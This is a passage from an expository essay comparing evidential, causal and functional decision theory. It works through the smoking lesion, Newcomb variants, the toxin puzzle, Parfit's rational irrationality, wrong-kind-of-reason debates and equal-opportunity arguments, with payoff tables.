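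Seven years later, Yudkowsky and Soares used the smoking lesion as evidence against EDT, saying that EDT's poor performance there independently shows it to be irrational. If the problem is unfair, it is odd to hold anyone's losses in it against their theory. The two positions are compatible only because they suit different models of the lesion.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion have a 1% chance of surviving, and everyone else has a 99% chance. Suppose half the population has the lesion.

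- **The lesion determines who smokes.** Everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers average $11,000 and non-smokers average $990,000, exactly like two-boxers and one-boxers. But a smoker with the same arteries and a different decision procedure would have averaged only $10,000. The gap comes from comparing people with different bodies, as Yudkowsky said in 2010.
- **The lesion is independent of how people decide.** Half of all CDT followers have it, and so do half of all EDT followers. Those who smoke average $501,000 and those who abstain average $500,000. Everyone faces the same risk, so the problem is action-determined. An EDT follower who abstains throws away $1,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2017.

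However, the second model is a flawed test of EDT. An EDT follower abstains because she thinks smoking would be a sign that *she* has the lesion. But among people who decide as she does, smoking would not be a sign of the lesion, because the lesion doesn't affect what they choose. She therefore loses $1,000 because of a false belief.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede this later in the same paper, when they write out the full model. They suppose that the lesion changes what people want, so that smoking is worth $1,000 to those who have it and −$1 to everyone else, and that people can't tell which desires they have. An FDT follower with the lesion assigns some probability p to having it, calculates that smoking gains her p × $1,000, and smokes. To make an EDT follower abstain, they have to give her false beliefs about the world. If she lives among other EDT followers, none of them smoke, so smoking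 cannot be correlated with the lesion. To make her beliefs accurate, they would have to put her among people who decide differently and keep her from knowing this. They also accept that an EDT follower who could feel her own craving would have a defence, since she would already have learned from it whatever she could learn from smoking. They conclude that the problem is "more unfair to EDT than is generally supposed" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

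A case from Soares and Fallenstein is a better test. An AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends a message asking for $100 million in just two cases, when there is no scandal and the system would pay, or when there is a scandal and it would refuse. A system that follows EDT pays, because once it has received the message, paying is proof that there is no scandal. Its average loss is 0.4% of $150 million plus 99.6% of $100 million, or $100.2 million. A system that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average. The problem is policy-determined, and the EDT system loses even though it has no false beliefs.

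### Between a lesion and a predictor

Some cases are hard to place on either side. Omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill. Suppose some physical condition makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats the condition like a lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another person looks for the condition and puts the money in the opaque box of anyone who has it. Because somebody is now making a prediction, FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that adding an intermediary should matter so much.

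In the exchange omnizoid reports, fellow blogger Heighn replies that the intermediary sees only the condition, so the case is still a smoking lesion problem. omnizoid answers that the intermediary looks at the agent's brain and acts on what the agent will decide.

Both could be right, depending on what the condition is. We can tell by imagining the same person with a different decision procedure and asking whether the intermediary would treat her differently. If the condition is a gene, he would not, and she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If it is the arrangement of neurons that makes the decision, a new procedure would change it, and the case is Newcomb's problem. An intermediary makes no difference in itself. Conditions in between can correlate only loosely with her choice, and somewhere along that range the better policy switches. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake, it switches when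 one-boxers are 0.1 percentage points more likely than two-boxers to find the box full. At that point the two policies pay the same on average, so the switch is less alarming than MacAskill suggests.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Yudkowsky and Soares's problem about a mind reader who pays people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem came up again in a 2026 online debate, under the name Newcomb's Revenge. In the version in the essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a being called Omicron lets the agent take or leave $1,000. It also gives her $1,000,000 if she would take the $1,000 in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, run by a being called Omega. A CDT follower would take Omega's $1,000, so she gets $1,001,000 from Omicron. An FDT follower who would refuse Omega's $1,000 gets only $1,000 from Omicron.

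The essay replies that Omicron has to simulate the agent to find out what she would do. As with the mind reader, an FDT follower who knew the whole set-up would take the $1,000 both times, so FDT loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes she is facing an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If that sort of deception is allowed, it is just as easy to make CDT lose. In Newcomb's Apology, the million goes to people who would *refuse* Omega's $1,000, so an FDT follower gets $1,001,000 and a CDT follower gets $1,000.

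A commenter on the essay objects that a simulated agent who knows about Omicron is no longer a good guide to how the real agent would treat Omega. The author answers that the simulated agent would know only how likely she is to be a simulation. In his example, the amounts are $1 and $1,000 in "Mini Newcomb" and $1 million and $1 billion in "Bloody Revenge", where the billion depends on the agent's answer in Mini Newcomb. An FDT follower who cares equally about both problems should take the dollar in Mini Newcomb, because she would be giving up about $1,000 there to win a billion in Bloody Revenge.

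This is a good defence of FDT, but it means that an FDT follower can no longer say what she would do in Newcomb's problem without saying what else might depend on her answer. With the original stakes and perfect prediction, she should switch to taking both boxes once she thinks there is roughly an even chance that Omicron is behind the offer. Newcomb's Revenge is not decision-determined, since the real agent never meets Omega, but it is policy-determined if her policy includes her response to Omega's offer.

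### Procreation

Schwarz gives another case in which FDT followers do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had any, and he would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, which makes him miserable. CDT recommends against it because his father's choice is in the past, so he would avoid that misery by following CDT.

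In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn calls this unfair because it punishes people for following FDT, not for what they decide. A commenter on Schwarz's post had complained in 2022 that the payoffs change with the player's theory. A CDT follower chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT follower chooses between a bad life and none. omnizoid replies that FDT followers could do better by following CDT. Heighn answers that the only choice was whether to have children, so following CDT was not an option.

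Heighn is wrong if the policy test is applied literally. The father is part of the world, and he has already had a son. Whatever procedure the son uses to decide, he will be miserable if he has children and content if he does not. A son who has children out of religious duty is as miserable as one who has them because of FDT. The problem is even action-determined, and everyone, including CDT followers, agrees that losses count in problems of that class.

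But the complaint has some merit. The father plays the same role as the fixed program in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Every player has such a father, but only FDT followers share his decision procedure, and the best choice is the opposite of the one he made. The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares's game against a copy of an FDT agent, which they regard as unfair.

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn offers a repaired version, Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever theory his son follows. FDT followers then live miserably, while CDT followers probably never exist, so Heighn concludes that FDT wins. This change is like replacing the fixed program in the other room with a copy of whoever is playing. Both versions of Procreation are policy-determined, but they favour different theories.

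Another commenter on Schwarz's post argues that Procreation is impossible because the father's existence did not depend on his own choice in the way that the son's does, so FDT would have told the father not to have children. Schwarz replies that he said only that the son has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. The case can be made consistent if the father had similar evidence about the grandfather, and so on back. The chain has to start with an ancestor who had children for some other reason or was misled about his own father. But the son's beliefs about his father can still be true, so the objection does not rescue FDT from the case.

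### Passes and failures

| Problem | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Policy-determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor equally accurate for all procedures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's footnote | No | No | Only if policies can include coin tosses |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, twin copied from whoever plays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, twin a fixed program that always cooperates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
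| Transparent boxes | No | No | Yes |
| Mechanical blackmail | No | No | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver checks past behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver foresees payment | No | No | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver detects lies | No | No | No |
| Smoking lesion, comparing people with and without the lesion | No | No | No |
| Smoking lesion, same risk of the lesion for all procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
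| Soares and Fallenstein's scandal message | No | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's Revenge | No | No | Only if the policy covers Omega's offer |
| Procreation, father follows FDT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procreation*, father follows the son's theory | No | No | Yes |

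## Rewards for a choice and rewards for a state of mind

Gibbard and Harper said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and Lewis agreed. Philosophers who write about reasons have studied clearer cases, in which someone pays people for having a particular intention, desire or belief. Getting into such a state of mind can be worthwhile even when acting on it would be foolish. If the one-boxer's million is a reward for a state of mind, a two-boxer can admit that she would like to be a one-boxer and still take both boxes.

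### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her bank account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and pour the toxin away.

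She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will then only make her ill. So she expects not to drink, which means she doesn't intend to. She can't avoid this problem by planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't really have it.

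The contract forbids her from giving herself a separate reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, and from using hypnosis or deliberate forgetting. Kavka also rules out the argument a one-boxer might make, that she should drink because drinking is a sign of having won. When she looks for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, she learns that nobody has had the offer before (or, in Kavka's alternative, that past winners drank less often than past losers).

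Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, so people cannot form them at will. On his account, the prize gives the woman a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He allows that forming the intention may be extremely difficult rather than strictly impossible. The explanation is still disputed. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, discusses several rival answers, including the view that the prize is not a real reason for the intention.

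### Rational irrationality

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a more violent example, which he credits to the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber will start shooting the man's children unless he opens it within five minutes, and the police are fifteen minutes away. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car.

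The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he wants his children killed because he loves them. Torture doesn't work either, since he says it is agony and asks for more. No threat will now get the safe open, so the robber can only leave.

Parfit argues that any plausible theory of rationality would endorse taking the drug, and that the man still acts irrationally under its influence. He calls this "rational irrationality". It would also be irrational for the man to sober up before the robber leaves, so the case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it.

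This can happen without a threat. In Parfit's example, Kate believes that only her own happiness matters to how well her life goes, but she most wants her books to be good. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. Each bout of overwork is irrational by her own standard. But if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall, so by the same standard she should keep the desire.

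Parfit uses these cases to defend the self-interest theory, according to which each person should do what makes her own life go best. Some people would be worse off if they always acted that way. But under the theory, those people should change their dispositions if they can, so their bad results don't come from following it. A causal decision theorist can make a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, since she too would bind herself in advance if she could.

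In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says decision theorists commonly accept that being irrational is sometimes advantageous, and gives blackmail, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the transparent boxes as examples.

### The wrong kind of reason

Someone's generosity is a reason to admire her. An offer of money for admiring her also seems to be a reason, but of a different kind. Sharadin (2015) uses this example in *Reasons Wrong and Right* to introduce the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, the problem of explaining the difference.

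The usual terms come from Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001). An **object-given reason** for an attitude comes from facts about what the attitude is directed at, such as the woman's generosity. A **state-given reason** comes from facts about having the attitude, such as the payment for admiring her. In the toxin puzzle, the million is a state-given reason for the intention, and anything good about drinking the toxin would be an object-given reason.

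The problem is pressing for philosophers who define a valuable thing as one we have reason to favour. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) discuss an example in which an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you want a saucer of mud. You seem to have a reason to want the mud, but that doesn't make the mud valuable.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think an obvious repair, counting only object-given reasons, fails because anyone can restate a fact about the attitude as a fact about its object. If wanting the mud would save you from pain, then the mud has the property that wanting it would save you from pain. That looks like a verbal trick, so they change the example to a demon who will punish you unless you admire the demon himself. His readiness to punish you is a real feature of the object of your admiration, and it gives you a strong reason to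 admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable.

Some philosophers think you have a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to try to, but no reason to admire him. Parfit defends this view with the case of someone who knows that he will be tortured tomorrow. If he wanted to be tortured, he could spend today looking forward to it, but wanting torture for its own sake would still be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* notes that one can treat Pascal's wager the same way, with the hope of heaven as a reason to get yourself to believe in God but not a reason to believe. Persson defends the view by asking which response a piece of reasoning directly justifies. Thinking about the demon's threat can lead you directly to try to admire him, but presumably not directly to admire him.

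Pragmatists count the threat as a reason for the attitude itself. Useful effects give us reasons for acts, so Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen see no ground for treating attitudes differently. They also borrow an objection from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson and apply it to a courtier of Cleopatra's. The queen has ordered an unjust execution, and the courtier's anger would be fitting but would put him in danger. Gibbard, who co-wrote the remark about rewarding irrationality, holds that the courtier has reason to be angry and reason to want not to be. But then, if the courtier always felt what he judged he had reason to feel, he would be angry and wish in vain that he weren't. Andrew Reisner imagines a demon who will blow up the world unless you believe something that your evidence counts against. Chappell (2009) reports in *Who has intuitions about whether there are state-given reasons?*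 that Reisner thinks it absurd that being perfectly reasonable could require you to let the world end.

The analogy with acts is weaker than it looks. Chappell (2010), in *Rational Irrationality and Act/Attitude Asymmetries*, points out that wanting mud is distinct from the mud itself, whereas doing an act is not distinct from the act to be done. We therefore can't infer from the fact that useful acts are worth doing that useful attitudes are worth having, since they may be worth only acquiring. Rabinowicz answers in the comments that an act does have an object, the state of affairs it brings about, and that one can have reason to bring about a bad state of affairs because bringing it about is valuable.

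This argument may not matter for decision theory, because both sides agree about the act. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count the million as a genuine reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not as a reason to drink it. They put Newcomb's problem in the same category, saying that the predictor rewards people for having a self-denying disposition and that acting on that disposition does them no good.

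### From a good disposition to a good act

The philosopher David Gauthier disagrees about the act. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier first claims that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, because this brings the best results. He then claims that it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) supports the second step with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, and she will help him if she expects him to help her in return. But he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her, so once she has helped him he will gain nothing by returning the favour. She can see this, so they each harvest alone and both end up worse off.

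The farmer would like to give her a sincere assurance, but he can't if he believes he will have no good reason to keep it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons and should compare whole courses of action. The best one he can choose is to give the assurance and then keep it. Giving it sincerely and then breaking it would be even better for him, but nobody can choose that as a single plan, just as Kavka's subject can't plan to intend to drink the toxin and then change her mind. By the same reasoning, she should intend to drink it and then do so.

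Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this with a case set on a desert island. Two men can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which works until the first man has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die.

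Gauthier later revised the principle, so that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the person still has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit replies that if the disposition saved the man's life a year ago, the revised principle still implies that he should die for the coconut, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. The man on the island would then not have to die, but the argument about the farmer would fail, because the farmer's trustworthiness helps him while his neighbour is deciding whether to help and is only a disadvantage afterwards.

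The timing objection is strong against a principle that counts any act as rational if it comes from a useful disposition. It is weaker against FDT, whose followers would refuse to hand over the coconut only if such lapses were rare enough, just as they would refuse a fallible blackmailer only if his mistakes were rare enough. Parfit would find it hard to accept that refusing is rational even then.

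The two men also argued about the robbery. Gauthier says that the drugged man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he achieves nothing. Under Gauthier's principle, the burning is still rational because it results from a state that is good for him to be in.

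Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his account of rationality, and that this supports the account. His argument resembles the inference that a decision theory is correct because the people who follow it end up wealthier. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The reward might be an excellent reason to acquire the belief, but it would not make the belief true. Gauthier himself accepted that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. So if a problem rewards people for *accepting* a decision theory, those rewards are not evidence for the theory.

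*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's approach in response to these objections and defends the repaired version against CDT. It concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either theory, but argues that the repaired version better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, put the two-boxer's position into a dialogue in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she isn't the type of person who the predictor thinks will refuse the $1,000, so $1,000 was the most she was going to get. Irene asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says yes, and Irene thinks she has won. But Rachel sees no conflict between wishing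 to be that type and thinking that one should take the $1,000 whatever type one is. (Joyce adds that she is wishing for Irene's options, which is a separate defence.)

Rachel's answer has the same form as Parfit's treatment of the robbery. The million is a reason to become the kind of person who refuses the thousand, but not a reason to refuse it.

Yudkowsky thinks this misdescribes what Rachel wants. Irene would have got the million whatever algorithm led her to take one box, so he thinks Rachel envies Irene "her choice, and only her choice". In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses Parfit's arguments to reply that Rachel doesn't envy the choice. She would most like to have a one-boxer's disposition when the predictor looks, and then surprise everyone by taking both boxes and leaving with $1,001,000.

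### What Newcomb's predictor rewards

A commenter objects that the examples of profitable irrationality in Chappell's post, such as a demon who tortures anyone above a certain level of rationality, have nothing to do with what people choose. If Newcomb's predictor ignores people's reasons, it rewards only the state of being someone who will take one box.

To test this, we can turn the toxin puzzle into a Newcomb problem. Suppose the woman would pay $10,000 to avoid a day's illness and can't check her bank account before deciding whether to drink. In one version, the billionaire uses Kavka's scanner. In the other, he uses a perfect predictor and pays her if she is going to drink.

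| What she does | Scanner detects intention | Predictor foresees drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink at midnight, drinks | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Intends to drink at midnight, doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Doesn't intend to drink at midnight, drinks | −$10,000 | $990,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink at midnight, doesn't drink | $0 | $0 |

With the scanner, the million depends on what a woman intends at midnight. Two women who both leave the toxin alone can end up $1,000,000 apart if only one of them intended to drink it, so the problem is not policy-determined. With the predictor, the million depends on whether she drinks, whatever she intended at midnight. That version is decision-determined, and is Newcomb's problem with an illness in place of the $1,000.

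Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are therefore wrong to treat the two cases alike, at least if the predictor is equally accurate for everyone. They say the predictor rewards people for not being greedy, but it also pays greedy one-boxers. We can tell the two kinds of reward apart by looking at what someone gets when she acts out of character. The problem rewards a state of mind if she gets the prize that goes with her character, and a choice if she gets the prize that goes with her act.

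Chappell's plan for Rachel also depends on treating a disposition as a tendency that she can have and still not act on in a particular case. This could fool a predictor who studied only her general tendencies, but it would not fool a perfect predictor of her choice, and it usually would not fool one that is 99% accurate about everyone. Someone who hopes to seem like a one-boxer and then take both boxes is a two-boxer, and will average $11,000 unless appearances can fool the predictor, as they can fool the lie-detecting driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

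Rachel can grant all of this and still take both boxes. Parfit argues against Gauthier that acts resulting from a good disposition are often mere side-effects, because the disposition would bring its benefits without them. He accepts that if the acts were necessary to the success of a good policy, they could not be bad for the agent. In Kavka's puzzle, drinking the toxin is unnecessary, since someone can win the million without it. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, nobody wins the million without taking one box. But taking one box doesn't cause the money to be there, so a causal decision theorist will call it a side-effect too. Rachel and the one-boxer disagree about whether "necessary" should mean causally necessary, and the distinction between acts and states of mind can't settle that disagreement.

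Given this distinction, she can still complain, as Lewis does, that the reward comes before the choice, but she can't fairly say that the predictor rewards a state of mind instead of a choice.

The complaint about states of mind has more force in the toxin puzzle itself, though it doesn't excuse every loss. The highest payoff, $1,000,000 with no illness, goes to a woman who sincerely expects to drink and turns out to be wrong about herself. A decision theory is no worse for failing to produce that mistake. But for a woman who knows that she always carries out her intentions, the scanner is as good as a predictor. If she intends to drink and does so, she ends up $990,000 ahead of a CDT follower without having been wrong about anything.

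## Comparing agents who had the same options

Joyce's Rachel also defended herself by saying that Irene had better options. Most two-boxers choose in front of an empty box and most one-boxers in front of a full one, so a typical two-boxer never had a million dollars to take. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence. It assumes that a comparison is fair only if the agents' boxes held the same money, whereas the tests on payoff mechanisms require that the same rules apply to everyone.

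### Full boxes and empty boxes

Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Box full | Box empty | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 better off than one-boxers among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. But one-boxers average $979,000 more overall, because far more of them had full boxes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If half the one-boxers and half the two-boxers had full boxes, as half of all 2,000 people do, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

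The group averages are the right figures for someone who is betting on which of two strangers will leave richer and knows only what each will take. They are also right for someone who can still decide what kind of chooser to be before the predictor examines her. But they don't measure how a particular contestant would have done if she had chosen differently and the contents of the boxes had been the same. For that we have to compare contestants whose boxes had the same contents, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

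Schwarz defends the second comparison in a 2021 blog post about a book by Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT endorsers eat better, but nobody would count that in favour of CDT.

The dinner is unfair by anyone's standard, since the menu depends on what guests have endorsed and not on what they order. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) gives a harder case. In "Bluecomb", an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes one box usually gets $1,000,000, and a green-eyed man who takes both usually gets $1,000, although he chose better. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers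 tend to have. Two-boxers lack this property, just as the green-eyed man lacks blue eyes, so Wells thinks they are no more to blame than the green-eyed man for getting less money.

As with the intermediary in MacAskill's example, it matters whether a different decision procedure would have changed the property. A different procedure would not have changed the green-eyed man's eye colour, but it could have changed the two-boxer's brain scan. The opportunity defence does not account for this difference, because nobody can change their eye colour or a past scan at the moment of choice.

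The defence also assumes that the agent cannot control the contents, so it does not apply to someone who may be the predictor's simulation, as in Neal's account of near-perfect prediction.

### A loss with equal opportunities

Wells accepts the opportunity defence but still allows that wealth can be evidence of good choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same chance of a cheque, so the payers do worse on average only because they chose to pay.

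Wells wanted a problem that was fair in this way but where EDT and CDT disagreed. Frank Arntzenius had already proposed one. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If it will, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if it won't, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So a follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

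Evidentialists reply that among people who have heard the same thing from the predictor, those who back the Red Sox always do better. Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument fails. He adds that CDT doesn't consistently favour the Yankees, because someone who has heard that her bet will lose, and who expects to back the Yankees, has reason to think the Red Sox will win.

Wells's own problem, "Newcomb Coin Toss", adds a predictor and a light to the game with the cheque and the invoice:

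1. A fair coin decides whether the box contains the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box or take it for free. It turns the light on if the box has the cheque and it expects her to take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box has the invoice and it expects her to buy. In the other two cases it tosses a coin to set the light.
3. The player either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to avoid looking.
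4. She buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for free.

A follower of EDT who has seen whether the light is on will buy the box, even though its contents are the same if she takes it for free. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys, the predictor expected her to, and the light could then be on only if the box has the cheque, so she expects to gain $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, there is a one in three chance of the invoice, so she expects to gain about $2,667. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by buying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free. EDT therefore favours buying by about $333 whether the light is on or off.

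Before she looks, she can foresee all this and doesn't like it:

| What the player does | With the cheque | With the invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then takes the box for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Pays not to look, then takes the box for free | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Looks, then buys the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

The EDT follower knows she will buy if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 and loses $1,000 a game on average. The CDT follower looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000. The coin determines the contents before the predictor acts, so the EDT follower can't say that she had worse boxes.

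The EDT follower might instead blame her inability to commit in advance. If she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would do as well as anyone. Wells answers that the CDT follower can't commit in advance either, so this inability can't explain why only the EDT follower loses money.

Paying to avoid information doesn't by itself make EDT followers poorer than CDT followers. Wells also describes a Newcomb's problem in which people must pay a fee to avoid looking inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 90% reliable predictor, an EDT follower would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she would take both boxes if she looked. If the fee is small, she ends up far richer than a CDT follower. Wells therefore needed the coin to stop the predictor from favouring EDT followers.

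### Did they face the same choice?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells did not describe a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. Ahmed distinguishes four problems that Wells's example might be describing and argues that EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each, though the EDT followers typically have better opportunities. He also offers a different case in which the two groups have equal opportunities and CDT followers end up poorer.

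In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) explains the objection in terms of what the players know. At the first stage, the EDT follower knows she will buy if she looks, so looking is worth −$2,000 to her. The CDT follower knows she won't buy, so looking is worth $1,000 to her. Ahmed thinks this difference makes the comparison unfair, even though the boxes are the same.

Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can consistently raise this objection. In Newcomb's problem, too, followers of the two theories have different beliefs, since the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If that makes a comparison unfair, the original argument from the one-boxers' wealth fails as well. But in Newcomb's problem, the two agree about how likely the million is given each choice, and disagree only because they expect to choose differently. At the first stage of Wells's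 problem, they disagree about what will follow even if both choose to look. An evidentialist could reasonably count a comparison as fair only if the agents agree about what is likely to follow from each choice.

Weatherson therefore offers a game meant to avoid the objection. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. He wants to guess correctly, and he has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would say on heads and what she would say on tails. If her word tells him nothing, or surprises him, he guesses at random. The player's points are:

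| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "down", the demon has probably predicted it and will guess correctly, which gives her 44 points. If she says "up", he has probably predicted that she always says "up", so he will guess at random and she will average 34. So she says "down" on tails, but this lets the demon infer heads when she says "up". She therefore gets only 40 points on heads and averages 42 over the whole game. A follower of a version of CDT proposed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow says "up" both times, so the demon guesses at random and she averages 127.

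If the prize of 400 were reduced to less than 60, the EDT follower would be richer on average. But that prize matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case both theories recommend the same choice. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use average wealth to argue against CDT.

An EDT follower can still point out that on tails, where the theories disagree, she gets 44 points to her rival's 34. She does worse overall only because of heads, when she says the same word as her rival and gets fewer points for it. She can complain that she had worse prospects on heads, as a two-boxer would, or that she had different evidence, as Ahmed does about Wells's problem. If she makes either complaint, she accepts that a lower average isn't enough to refute a theory.

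*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a loss that doesn't depend on any later choice. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes green or red. Green is a 90% reliable sign of heads, and red is a 90% reliable sign of tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

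John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself, so red is a weaker sign of tails. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. But people who pay face torture as often as people who don't, and they also lose a dollar or two.

The coin gives everyone equal opportunities, and binding wouldn't help, because John has no later decision to protect. But the case depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers think that when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at some point. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that if these philosophers are right, paying would not make torture seem any less likely.

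### What counts as an opportunity

Ahmed's argument in the Frankfurt paper is about the word "opportunity". Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which someone seems responsible for an act even though he could not have done anything else. Ahmed starts from a version in which a neurosurgeon called Black puts a chip in Jones's brain before the 2008 US presidential election. Jones votes by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama. The chip monitors his brain for a pattern that always occurs shortly before someone chooses M, but is sometimes not followed by that choice. If the chip detects the pattern, Black makes Jones choose Obama. In fact the pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. The usual verdict is that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

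Ahmed changes the example one step at a time. In all four cases the pattern never occurs and Jones presses O.

| What Black would do on detecting the pattern | Jones's opportunities, according to Ahmed |
|---|---|
| Make Jones choose Obama | He can't vote for McCain |
| Nothing, because the chip only records | He can vote for McCain |
| Make the voting machine record Obama for either button | He can press M, but he can't record a vote for McCain |
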